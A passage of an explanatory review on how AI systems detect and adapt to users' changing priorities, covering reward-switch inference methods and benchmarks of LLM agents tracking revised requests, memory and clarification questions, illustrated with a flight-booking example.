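A model can explain any behaviour if it is allowed enough switches, so the method has to favour fewer. Shehab and colleagues use a formula for all the rewards consistent with someone's behaviour, which allows a different reward at every step. From that set, they pick the sequence with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending an interval for as long as one unchanging reward can explain everything in it. When none can, it marks a switch and begins a new interval. They prove that this always finds the smallest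 possible number of switches, and does so efficiently.

The tests used a five-by-five grid with 50 time steps and five real switches, and were run with ten random sets of rewards. Given either the exact probability of every action or 8 million recorded trajectories, the algorithm found all five switches every time. It found an average of 3.5 with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000, but never more than the true number. All the trajectories followed the same schedule of switches, whereas a single traveller supplies only one trajectory and other travellers change at different times. The algorithm also has to start at the end of a record, so it suits the analysis of completed records rather than live detection.

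Shehab and colleagues also tested a version for gradual change, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a few unknown features and the weights drift over time. It recovered the two true features, which rewarded being at home and being at water. The learned reward also worked well, and better than a fixed reward, on grids with added walls or cells where the agent tended to get stuck.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, May 2026) presents PRISM, the most recent of these methods. Earlier methods handled the past in limited ways. One treated the reward as changing smoothly, another made the next goal depend only on the present one, and a third used a fixed number of previous steps. In the third approach, the number of combinations grows quickly with each added step. A maze with 127 positions requires 16,129 combinations for two steps.

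PRISM uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. At each step, the network gives a probability to each possible goal, and PRISM combines it with the action taken:

P(goal k) = f(k) × π(a | s, k) / Σ f(j) × π(a | s, j)

f(k) is the network's probability for goal k, and π(a | s, k) is the probability that someone pursuing that goal would take action a in situation s. The sum runs over all the goals. This is Bayes' rule with the network supplying the starting belief. PRISM uses the results to re-estimate the reward behind each goal, retrains the network on the new assignments, and repeats both steps until the answers settle.

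Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM in three settings. In one, a simulated grid, an agent headed for a goal, but its chance of giving up rose by 15 percentage points each time it ran into a barrier, up to 90%. PRISM predicted the agent's actions better than four other methods, though the one that considered only the present goal came close. They also report that PRISM had the smallest errors in estimating how valuable each situation was to the agent under both goals, but their table supports this only for giving up. When the agent was still pursuing its goal, PRISM's average error was 2.40, compared with 2.06 for a method that assumed a single fixed reward.

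The second setting used recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours and could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. PRISM separated their movements into seeking water, returning home and exploring. On recordings not used in training, its log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the best earlier method tested and −0.87 for a version of PRISM limited to one goal. If these are averages per move, PRISM gave the mouse's actual next move a probability of about 52%, compared with 48% and 42% for the other two. Most of the gain came from allowing several goals, and the better treatment of history added less.

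The third used recordings of people operating a robot arm. PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. Predictions kept improving as the researchers allowed more goals, up to the maximum of six, but the researchers reported four because further divisions produced fragments too short to name. An operator who stops grasping and starts carrying has moved to the next part of the job, but what she cares about may not have changed. PRISM finds changes in immediate goals, and deciding whether any of them is a value shift requires further judgement.

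PRISM also needs the complete recording before it starts, which Sheng and colleagues say rules out real-time monitoring. They tried a variant that could lead to live use. It predicted behaviour about as well, but the rewards it recovered were harder to interpret.

### Turning new weights into new behaviour

The most direct way for a system to use new weights is to plan again. Choosing between two flights only requires recalculating two totals. But replanning a long task with many possible sequences of actions may not finish before the next decision is due, so some systems do most of the computation in advance.

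The traffic-light controller of Korecki and colleagues does this with a separate neural network for each objective. One learned to minimise the number of times that cars stop, and the other to minimise the time they spend waiting. At every decision, each network scores the available actions, the controller rescales its scores to add up to one, and the drivers' votes weight the results:

score(action) = w₁ × q₁(action) + w₂ × q₂(action)

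Suppose the network for stops gives 0.9 to keeping the lights as they are and 0.1 to changing them, while the network for waiting gives 0.45 and 0.55. If 60% of drivers vote for shorter waits, keeping the lights scores 0.63 and changing them scores 0.37. The minority's objective prevails because the choice matters much more for stops than for waiting. Majority voting would give all the weight to shorter waits, so the lights would change.

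In simulation, a controller trained only to reduce stops never changed the lights, so cars on one road waited forever, while one trained only to reduce waiting changed them constantly. The combined method balanced the two objectives, and proportional voting did better than majority voting at four of the six traffic levels tested. In light traffic, however, a single network trained on a fixed combination of both objectives did better than either voting method. Separate networks still have an advantage because new votes take effect at once, without retraining, and designers can add an objective by training one more network.

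The weakness is that each network predicts the future as if it would control every later decision. In a booking system built this way, one network would rate flight A as if it could then choose the cheapest hotel, while another would rate flight B as if it could then choose the nearest. When the networks vote on the hotel, the result may match neither plan.

A weight-conditioned policy avoids this by using one network trained to act under many different sets of weights. The network takes the current weights and the situation as inputs, so changing the weights changes its behaviour immediately. However, it may perform poorly with weights unlike those used in training.

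Most such policies rely on someone to supply the weights. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduced dynamic preference inference, in which an agent infers the weights during interaction. A recurrent network takes the last few states (three in the main experiments) and outputs a range of plausible weights. The agent draws several candidates from that range and acts on the one with the highest expected weighted return.

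The method infers the agent's own trade-off and uses no evidence from a user. In training, a set of weights counts as more probable the higher the return it gives the agent, and a further term steers the weights away from objectives that are currently out of reach. A booking system that set its weights this way might give more weight to travel time whenever fast flights are easy to find, and less weight to price when everything is expensive, which is when a traveller on a tight budget would most want it to prioritise price.

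Cao and colleagues tested dynamic preference inference in simulated environments where conditions changed suddenly. In one, an agent queuing for food had to balance its energy against the unfairness of pushing in. With dynamic preference inference, the agent got food in 40.0% of attempts, compared with 25.1% for the best alternative, a rule-based method that used Q-learning. When dynamic preference inference also used Q-learning, it reached only 29.1%, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the gain in this test may come from the choice of training algorithm. In a maze with moving hazards, deadlines and limited energy, the method succeeded in 59.0% of attempts, while none of the main alternatives passed 1.2%. It still succeeded in 42.9% with Q-learning, so the algorithm can't explain most of that gap. But the researchers chose environments in which an agent can hardly succeed without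 changing its priorities, and the results don't show how much the method would help in ordinary tasks.

A designer could keep the weight-conditioned policy and feed it weights inferred from a traveller's bookings. The system wouldn't have to decide which kind of trip comes next. After six bookings of A and one of B, with a switch rate of 0.1, the probability that her next trip is for business is 0.406. Her expected hourly value is therefore about $41, just over the $40 break-even, so the system should recommend B even though leisure is still more likely.

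## Keeping up with changes of mind in conversation

In conversation, a traveller can say that her priorities have changed, so the system doesn't need to infer this from two bookings of flight B. LLM agents still make mistakes, because a new instruction doesn't erase what came before it. At every turn, the language model reads and continues the whole conversation so far, including all the user's earlier requests and the agent's replies.

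Suppose a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Boston. Flight A lands at 3 p.m. and flight B lands at 8.30 a.m. The agent proposes flight A, says that flight B is too expensive, and books an airport shuttle for 3.30 p.m. Then the traveller writes, "Never mind the price, I have to arrive before 9." The agent may keep recommending A. It may accept the deadline but reply that no suitable flight exists, because it has already rejected B. Or it may book B but leave the shuttle at 3.30 p.m., seven hours after she lands.

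All three errors come from stale intent, meaning a request or constraint that the user has replaced or withdrawn but that still affects the system's output. Deleting the word "cheapest" from the conversation would not be enough to prevent them, since the rejection of B and the shuttle booking would remain. *When Context Changes* (2026) includes similar planning tasks, in which a changed constraint invalidates an earlier proposal but the proposal stays in the conversation. The scoring checks whether a wrong answer matches the plan that would have been best under the old constraints. A match suggests stale intent, though it can't prove which part of the conversation caused the error.

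An agent can also discard earlier requests that still apply. If the traveller asked at the start for a hotel within walking distance of her meeting, she still wants one after changing her flight. *RealCLI* (2026) tested 11 models as agents that work through a computer's command line. They passed 98.8% of the scenarios in which requirements changed one after another, but only 54.4% of those that tested whether they kept earlier constraints, and 29.3% of those with conflicting instructions in different turns. Agents seem to find it easier to follow the latest message than to work out which earlier ones still apply.

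Most tests of this ability change a date, a filter or a whole task, and few change how much the user cares about price or time. They therefore show how well agents follow changes that users state, but provide little evidence of how well agents infer a user's new priorities.

### Noticing a new request

*Exploring Conversational Adaptability* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave train booking as an example of a task in which plans often change. It found that four LLMs often failed to follow users' latest intentions in long conversations, and that GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5.

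In *AgentChangeBench*, Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) tested agents that could also use software tools to act on requests. They wrote or adapted 315 customer-service tasks (50 for banking, 100 for airlines and 165 for retail). A language model plays a customer with one of five personalities and works through a list of goals that the agent cannot see. In one banking task, the customer asks the agent to unlock a card and then disputes a $149.99 charge.

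After each change of goal, Rana and colleagues count the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, first uses a relevant tool, and achieves the goal. If the customer changes her goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the delays are two, three and five turns. Their recovery rate counts a change as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human. An agent that replied "Of course, you need to arrive before 9" and then booked flight A would therefore count as having recovered.

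On the 50 newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Gemini often continued with the old plan for several turns. But Claude scored highest on the tasks themselves, with 69.9% against 59.5% for GPT-4o. This score combines correct actions, compliance with policy and giving the customer the right information. On the new retail tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 88.0% of changes, but 89.1% of its tool calls were redundant, largely because it kept repeating the same lookups.

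All three models are old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The test was also fairly easy, because the simulated customers often announced their changes and the new goal usually followed from the old one without contradicting it. For example, a customer who has unlocked her card might then want to dispute a charge.

### Which changes cause the most trouble

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, compared different kinds of change on the same problems. They took problems with known answers and built the conversations backwards. The last turn completes the original problem, and the earlier turns contain either invented details that the user later corrects or related tasks that lead up to the problem. This lets them mark the agent's final response against the original answer.

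A user in these conversations can reveal a new detail, revise an old one, or switch to another task that shares some details with the last. Someone looking for a restaurant might mention that she is vegan, change the location from New York to Brooklyn, or move on to booking a table. GPT-5.5 gave these percentages of correct answers:

| What happens in the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Coding |
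|---|---|---|---|---|
| User states the full request at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| User reveals two details later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| User revises two details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| User switches task twice | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| User does all of these | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revising two details, the closest match to replacing "cheapest" with "arrive before 9", lowered GPT-5.5's scores by at most four points. Its coding score rose by four points, but that is only two more of the 50 problems solved. Switching tasks lowered scores much more in maths and database queries, while in search the largest drop came from revealing details late.

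Tack and colleagues tested whether the agent had misunderstood the request or failed to act on it. After every turn of the maths conversations, they asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time with two revisions and 82% with two switches. They also restated the complete, correct request to GPT-5.5 at every turn. On database queries with task switches, this raised its score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the user asked for everything at once. Misunderstanding therefore explains a good part of the loss, but some of the loss remains even when the agent is given the correct request.

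Newer models have improved in coding but not in maths. With all six changes, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 82.0%, 83.0% and 80.5% in maths, and 0%, 62% and 80% in coding. GPT-5.1 scored so low in coding because it tended to use up the 100 tool calls it was allowed per turn, mostly on searching through the code.

### When outdated requests pile up

Two revisions did little harm, but a long conversation can contain many more. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built the IntentFlux benchmark to measure what happens as outdated information accumulates. They call the resulting failure "intent drift", which is easy to confuse with an agent gradually departing from the goal its operator assigned.

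IntentFlux treats a request as a set of requirements, G, which the user can edit in three ways:

Add(g): G becomes G ∪ {g}

Delete(g): G becomes G \ {g}

Replace(g, g′): G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

Here g is a requirement and g′ is its replacement. The symbol ∪ adds a requirement to the set, and \ removes one. The traveller's message replaces "cheapest" with "arrive before 9". Only the set after the last edit counts for the final answer.

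Some outdated requirements are values the user later replaces, such as the choice of programming language. Others are decoys, plausible constraints the user later withdraws. Zhang and colleagues kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the result from the original task's marking program, so agents can't ignore a withdrawal and still pass by luck. *TurnFlow* (2026) tests withdrawals with an anniversary dinner scenario, in which two of the guests' restrictions stop applying partway through the conversation.

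The 125 test tasks cover programming, maths, database queries, commands to software tools, descriptions of tables and summaries. The easy, medium and hard versions allow up to one, three and five replaced values per requirement, and the same numbers of decoys. At the end, the user asks for the final answer without repeating what she wants. The table gives the share of tasks that each model got fully right:

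| Model | Final request given directly | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
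| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

Every model lost more than half its fully correct answers in the hard version. The first column understates the models' ability because 42 of the tasks are descriptions and summaries, on which full marks are very hard to get. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on none of these. Of the other 83 tasks, it solved 79 when given the final request directly and 33 in the hard version.

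Harder conversations are also longer, averaging 37 turns in the hard version of a larger set of 627 tasks, compared with 13 in the easy version. To test the effect of length alone, Zhang and colleagues ran a control with Qwen3.5-122B in which the user gave all the final requirements in the first message and then kept confirming that nothing had changed. These conversations had as many turns as the ones with changes. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.778 for a single turn, 0.734 for the long conversations without changes, and 0.469 for those with changes, so length alone had a small effect overall. In maths, however, the model scored 0.667 in both kinds of long conversation, compared with 0.952 in a single turn.

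The control doesn't completely isolate the effect of stale intent. Its user states everything at the start, while in the other conversations the agent also has to piece the request together from many messages, which Tack and colleagues found can hurt performance by itself. Also, not all the errors come from obeying an old request. Zhang and colleagues read through failed conversations and found that agents often correctly left out requirements the user had deleted. With tool commands, a common mistake was to put a replacement value in the wrong place. A booking agent would make this mistake if it entered 9 a.m. as the latest departure time instead of the latest arrival time.

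A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also played the user in IntentFlux. A check of 100 of its messages found that 96% faithfully expressed the planned edit, and most of the others only repeated something. An audit could recover the intended final request for 95% of the test tasks, so confusing conversations can explain only a small part of the loss. A more important limitation is that the simulated user follows a prepared list of edits. A real traveller would probably object if the agent proposed flight A again, giving the agent another chance. She might also change two things in one sentence, or only hint at a change. Tack and colleagues' simulated users state one change at a time, mostly in stock phrases. The failure rates could therefore be too high or too low for real conversations. Neither study tested the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

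### Keeping a list of current requirements

Shortening the conversation leaves less outdated text for the model to read, but it changed scores only slightly when Zhang and colleagues tested two existing programs that do this on medium-difficulty conversations. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 without either program, 0.354 with one that keeps a running summary, and 0.392 with one that compresses the history in two stages. A short summary can still contain both "cheapest" and "arrive before 9" without showing which one applies.

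Their own method, StateForge, keeps an explicit list of active requirements. After each message from the user, a language model called the tracker updates the list. It records what the user asked for separately from the conclusions that follow, so that removing a requirement also removes the conclusions that depended on it. For the traveller, the list would begin with "cheapest fare", "flight A, because it is cheapest" and "shuttle at 3.30, because of flight A". After her message about arriving before 9, the tracker would remove all three and add the deadline. StateForge puts the updated list just before her latest message in the agent's input. It also checks the format of the final answer and can have the agent try again.

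StateForge raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, but the explicit list may not be the cause. In a separate run, the full system scored 0.428, while a simple recap of the conversation that used as many model calls and as much text scored 0.441. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the benefit could come from any reminder of what the user wants.

When Zhang and colleagues supplied the true final requirements instead of the tracker's list, the score rose to 0.549. Better tracking could therefore add about 0.08 to StateForge's result, still leaving it 0.229 below the single-turn score of 0.778. The agent in this test still had the whole conversation, including every outdated request and its conclusions from them. The remaining gap suggests that knowing the current request isn't enough if the old material can still influence the answer.

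One response would be to pass the final list to a new copy of the agent that has never read the conversation. If the list were perfect, this would amount to the single-turn condition. But if the tracker had dropped the hotel near the meeting, the new agent couldn't look back to discover the omission. It would also lose any useful work already done.

The list also has to be accurate to help. Trackers with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters did significantly worse than the 122-billion-parameter tracker, though one with 9 billion did not differ significantly from it. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) *StateWise* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that followed 89% of active constraints at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. Asking it to write out the current constraints before each answer made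 it perform worse. Its lists were correct only 0.3% of the time, because it left out some rules, confused others and invented new ones. *StateWise* proposes having a separate program compile the list.

Training can make an agent less dependent on an external tracker. Zhang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on examples in which a stronger model worked through the updates explicitly. Its score on changing conversations rose from 0.296 to 0.461 without StateForge, while its score on requests given directly fell slightly, from 0.745 to 0.718.

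### Changes after the agent has started acting

An agent that fills in forms or makes bookings can also leave a user's old request in place outside the conversation. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 165 tasks on copies of real websites. By default, the user interrupts 60% of the way through the agent's expected sequence of actions to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. In one task, the agent is comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when the user asks it to start from a place called Randyland. In the failed attempt, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reports times for the wrong route. In the successful attempt, it changes the field and recalculates both routes before answering.

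A list of requirements wouldn't be enough to fix the map. The agent must also check what it has already done against the new request, just as the traveller's agent must cancel the 3.30 shuttle as well as rebook her flight.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models, completing about 55% of tasks after the user added a requirement, while Mistral Large 3 completed about 22%. These figures don't show how much the interruption hurt performance, because Zou and colleagues marked the comparison runs against the updated request even though the agent never received the extra message. A fairer comparison would give the agent the complete request at the start. The same problem affects Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 5% success with no interruptions to 42% with three. Each interruption supplied information the agent needed, so a higher success rate was to be expected.

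Zhang and colleagues made the fairer comparison in a simulated environment where Qwen3.5-122B used live tools for tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings. Over 100 tasks, its partial-credit score was 0.697 when it received the final request directly and 0.594 when it had to follow changes. The changes led it to meet fewer requirements, but it fully completed 19% of tasks either way. When the user repeated the whole request at the end, the score rose to 0.720, which closed the gap. This is more encouraging than the tests without live tools, where even supplying the true final requirements left a large gap, but it comes from a single model. A traveller could apply this result by restating everything she wants before the agent buys the ticket.

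*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on travel planning, using 153 conversations about trips in China. Each model sees a profile of the traveller and can look up information such as hotels, trains and weather. At each turn it must produce an itinerary, ask for clarification or explain that no plan is possible. One score measures whether it carries out the new request, and another measures whether it preserves earlier requests that still apply. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model overall, scored 0.74 and 0.77 on these measures, compared with 0.56 and 0.55 for GPT-5.4.

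Recognising that a plan must change proved easier than changing it correctly. When bad weather or a closure disrupted a trip, Gemini chose the right kind of response 90% of the time but scored only 0.60 for carrying out the new requests. In long conversations that combined several updates, that score fell to 0.41 at a turn where the user's message was ambiguous. *TRIP-Bench* (2026) includes a harder set of travel conversations in which the user clarifies an ambiguous constraint only if the agent asks about it or gets it wrong. This comes close to a silent shift, a change of goal that the user doesn't fully announce.

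Even Gemini's valid itineraries often weighed the traveller's preferences badly. Gemini scored at least 0.95 for dates, hotels, party size and budget, but 0.39 for comfort and pace. Of its valid plans, 99% had a problem such as too little rest or a tight connection, so a plan could meet every explicit request and still exhaust a traveller who values her time and energy. The preferences were in the profile from the start, so better tracking of changes wouldn't have been enough.

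### Memory between conversations

When the traveller returns a month later, the old conversation may no longer fit in the text the model reads. Many agents therefore save notes about their users and consult them in later conversations. If the agent noted in July that she wanted the cheapest flight, it has to update the note when her preference changes, or the outdated request will carry over into later conversations.

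Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, tested four LLMs and six agents with memory systems on conversations spanning weeks to months. Their score rewards correct recall but also penalises answers that rely on outdated memories. The agents frequently used such memories, and the memory systems improved results only marginally. According to *Supersede* (2026), agents can understand an update when they read it but fail to keep it in a memory of limited size. The problem gets worse as the conversation grows, and neither a larger model nor a larger memory solves it. Training helped more, nearly doubling a small model's accuracy on updated information in tasks it had not seen before.

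A memory system that performs well on average may still be slow to adjust to changes. Zhang (2026), in *ShiftBench*, ranked memory methods by overall accuracy and by how well they recovered after a change. Among simple methods that search for matching words, those that ranked higher on accuracy tended to rank lower on recovery on one dataset (a correlation of −0.30). Choosing a method by overall accuracy could therefore mean choosing one of the worst at following changes. Most questions about a long history concern things that haven't changed, so a high average can hide frequent failures on the few that have.

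*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) studied how users want an agent to work with them, for example how often it should interrupt. Systems that searched a store of past notes did no better than systems with no memory, partly because they could fail to find a saved preference when it mattered. Agents that kept notes in files did better and captured more of the changes, but they still applied preferences in the wrong contexts. The traveller's "never mind the price" applied to one trip to Boston. If an agent saved it as a general preference, the agent would replace an outdated note with one that is wrong for her next holiday.

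## Deciding whether to ask before adapting

When the traveller returns for another flight and her priorities may have changed, the system can keep her old priorities and recommend flight A, adapt silently and recommend flight B, or ask what the trip is for.

Let p be the probability that she is travelling on business. Recommending A to a business traveller loses $240, and recommending B to a holidaymaker loses $150, so

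expected loss from A = 240 × p

expected loss from B = 150 × (1 − p)

Without asking, the system should switch to B once p passes 0.38. Now suppose that a question costs her the equivalent of $10 in time and annoyance, and that she answers truthfully. Asking pays whenever both expected losses exceed $10, which means whenever p lies between about 0.04 and 0.93. The range narrows as questions become more costly:

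| Cost of the question | Asking pays when p is between |
|---|---|
| $10 | 0.04 and 0.93 |
| $30 | 0.13 and 0.80 |
| $60 | 0.25 and 0.60 |
| $90 | 0.38 and 0.40 |
| More than $92 | never |

Asking can also shorten the detection delay. With a switch rate of 0.01, six bookings of A leave p at 0.01 before the seventh trip, so the system should recommend A without asking. If she then books B, p rises to 0.06 before the eighth trip and asking becomes worthwhile, whereas a system that never asks needs three bookings of B before it favours business. With a switch rate of 0.1, p never falls below 0.1, so without other cues the system would ask a long-time holidaymaker before every trip. A learner that assumes fixed weights would ask too late, because after six bookings of A it would need seven bookings of B before asking anything.

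These losses assume that she takes whichever flight the system books. If she can cancel for free, always spots a mistake and spends $30 worth of effort on rebooking, a $10 question is worthwhile only when p is between 0.33 and 0.67. Non-refundable tickets widen the range. A holidaymaker with a ticket for B won't write off $420 to save $150, so she takes the flight and loses the $150. A business traveller with a ticket for A can throw it away and buy B, which costs her $180 instead of $240. Asking is then worthwhile when p is between 0.06 and 0.93.

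### Putting the calculation into practice

This calculation is an example of what decision theorists call the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work from the 1950s and 1960s. Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the system's confidence, so the simpler rule of asking whenever confidence falls below a threshold can go wrong. If the system is 95% sure that the trip is a holiday, recommending A has an expected loss of $12, so a $10 question is worth asking. If it is 95% sure that the trip is for business, recommending B has an expected loss of $7.50, so the same question isn't worth asking.

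In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate the quantities in the calculation. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and predicts how she would answer a multiple-choice question in each case. It then re-estimates the probabilities for each possible answer and calculates how much the question would improve its final choice on average. If the expected improvement from the best question outweighs the burden of asking it, the model asks the question and repeats the process.

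In one test, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights she would prefer. Each flight had eight features, such as price, stops and airline. The other tests covered online shopping, guessing an animal and diagnosing an illness. The method, which needed no tuning, matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But users' preferences stayed fixed in these tests. The method also depends on the model's probabilities, so the agent won't ask if the model wrongly puts the probability of a holiday near 100%.

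The cost of a question is also hard to set. If the traveller's time is worth $80 an hour, a ten-second answer costs 22 cents, so annoyance would have to account for most of the $10. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a penalty based on message length, which is zero up to a word limit and then rises until the message reaches twice that limit. Timing matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites earlier research in which a task's outcome depended on when an interruption came. The booking system should ask before it plans a hotel and shuttle around flight A.

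The traveller's answer may also be wrong, because she clicked the first option or her trip mixes work and leisure. *CAPTURE* (2026), which is about distinguishing real preference changes from tampering with an agent's memory, assumes that each question has a fixed cost and some chance of a wrong answer. If one answer in ten is wrong, the range in which a $10 question is worth asking shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.79. If 32% are wrong, the error rate in Tulli and colleagues' study of questions about unstated goals, the range shrinks to between 0.27 and 0.51. *CAPTURE* offers no evidence on how accurate real answers are.

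### Silent changes and limited patience

A truthful answer can also go out of date, sometimes because the question itself made the user reconsider. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from IntentFlux, introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark that includes this possibility. Its 2,543 test cases are based on online shopping and on customer service for a retailer and an airline.

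Each case starts with a flawed request. The user may leave out a detail, state a wrong one, assume something false or write ambiguously. For example, someone who wants black jeans for under $20 might ask for jeans that fit her budget. If a flaw was meant to change the request, the researchers kept it only if it changed which answers would be correct. Leaving out the $20 limit raises the number of acceptable purchases from 14 to 25.

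During the conversation, the user's goal can change in four ways: she can add a requirement, drop one, replace one or move to a different task. She doesn't announce these changes, so the agent has to infer them from her later replies and her verdict on its proposals, which follow the new goal.

The user also has limited patience, normally 10 points. A question uses up 2 points and a rejected proposal 4, while looking things up uses none. When too few points remain for another question or proposal, the agent has to submit its best guess. An agent that asks three questions therefore has only enough points left for one rejected proposal.

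Some goal changes become possible when the user's patience falls to a set level, and each of these has a 60% chance of happening. Others happen after the agent asks about something the user might reconsider. She answers according to her old goal, then changes it. A change prompted by a question uses up one of the planned opportunities, so asking more questions doesn't raise the maximum number of changes an agent can face.

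In one shopping conversation, a user wants 22-inch natural hair extensions and says only that her budget has "a good upper limit". The agent asks what she means by natural and how much she can spend. She answers that she wants uncoloured black hair and can pay up to $120. The question also makes her want quality materials, but she doesn't mention this. The agent then tries to buy from the wrong page and loses 4 points of patience. Before its next attempt, she drops the requirements for natural hair and quality materials without telling the agent, and the purchase succeeds.

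### How much asking helped

Zhang and colleagues compared an agent that couldn't ask questions with seven published clarification methods and three agents of their own. The table includes the Self-Evolving Playbook, the most successful of those three overall. All used the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro and a cooperative simulated user. The shopping figures are average scores out of 100, including partial credit, and the other figures are percentages of tasks completed.

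| Method | Approach | Shopping | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Ask | Asks nothing | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Just Ask | Asks freely when the request seems unclear | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| AT-CoT | Identifies the type of ambiguity first | 54.5 | 66.2 | 55.3 |
| Belief Graph | Tracks uncertainty about each part of the request | 45.6 | 62.3 | 51.1 |
| ProductAgent | Asks what best separates the remaining options | 53.2 | 70.2 | 56.4 |
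| SAGE | Weighs each uncertain detail against the cost of asking | 54.8 | 69.7 | 58.2 |
| BED-LLM | Picks the most informative question | 56.0 | 70.2 | 59.0 |
| CTA | Compares the cost of acting now with the cost of asking | 53.2 | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | Tracks requirements, checks proposals and learns from earlier tasks | 58.0 | 71.4 | 59.5 |

In retail service, every method that asked questions did at least 12 percentage points better than No Ask. Gains were smaller for the airline and smallest in shopping, where Belief Graph did worse than No Ask. CTA is the method most like the calculation for the two flights, but it did slightly worse than Just Ask in shopping and retail. Calculating exactly whether to ask is of limited use when the system's probabilities are poor or the user's goal may change after she answers.

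The abstract describes the results as "far from oracle performance", where oracle performance is what an agent could achieve if users always communicated perfectly. The results tables do not include that condition. The closest comparison is with runs in which the opening request was still flawed but the goal stayed fixed. In those runs, Just Ask completed 86.9% of retail tasks, compared with 67.6% when goals could change, and the playbook completed 86.4%, compared with 71.4%. In shopping and airline service, keeping the goal fixed raised both methods' results by about 4 to 8 points. If removing the remaining flaws would not make the tasks harder, the gap to perfect communication must be at least this large.

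Many failures in retail came from pursuing the user's previous goal. When Just Ask failed there after a change that affected the correct answer, 72% of its final submissions would have satisfied the previous goal, compared with only 8% in shopping. Not all of these failures reflect poor tracking, because the cooperative user's goal can change just before the agent's first proposal without anything in the conversation revealing it. The agent then has to learn of the change from the rejection, and this user explains what is wrong only 30% of the time.

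The difficulty remained with stronger models. GPT-5.5 with the playbook did best in both service settings, completing 79.6% of retail tasks and 70.0% of airline tasks. In shopping, GPT-5.5 scored 48.0 with the playbook and 50.8 with Just Ask.

To check whether such problems occur outside simulations, Zhang and colleagues analysed 16,596 sessions recorded over ten weeks on an unnamed commercial agent platform. Two language models judged whether the user's later messages corrected or changed the original request. Among the sessions on which the models agreed, 23.7% showed some misalignment. These sessions needed more tool calls and received lower quality scores. But the figure includes misunderstandings as well as changes of mind, so it doesn't show how often users' goals shifted. The analysis also left out sessions with only one user message, and outsiders can't check it because the data are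 private.

### When questions exhaust the user

An agent can lower its score by asking too many questions. In shopping, CTA discovered all the hidden requirements in 48% of the tasks that had any, compared with 34% for Just Ask, but its overall score was slightly lower. It finished with an average of 1.5 points of patience, too few for another question. Likely one reason it scored lower is that it had used up the points it needed to recover from a rejected proposal.

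Many of the questions were also unnecessary. Averaged over the tasks, only 36% of Just Ask's questions in shopping concerned a requirement that was still hidden, compared with 59% in retail service. Questions can also be wasted when booking a flight. Knowing whether the trip is for business saves the traveller at most $92 on average, so asking ten questions at $10 each would cost more than the answers could save.

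How much a question costs also depends on the person. Drift-Bench++ simulates five decision-making styles taken from a psychological questionnaire. The table shows how three of their settings differ and how many retail tasks Just Ask completed with each:

| Style | Starting patience | Chance of withholding an answer | Chance that a relevant question prompts a change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
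| Rational | 10 | 0% | 20% | 67.6% |
| Dependent | 12 | 0% | 80% | 77.3% |
| Avoidant | 8 | 50% | 10% | 41.3% |
| Intuitive | 9 | 10% | 50% | 58.8% |
| Spontaneous | 7 | 5% | 60% | 48.7% |

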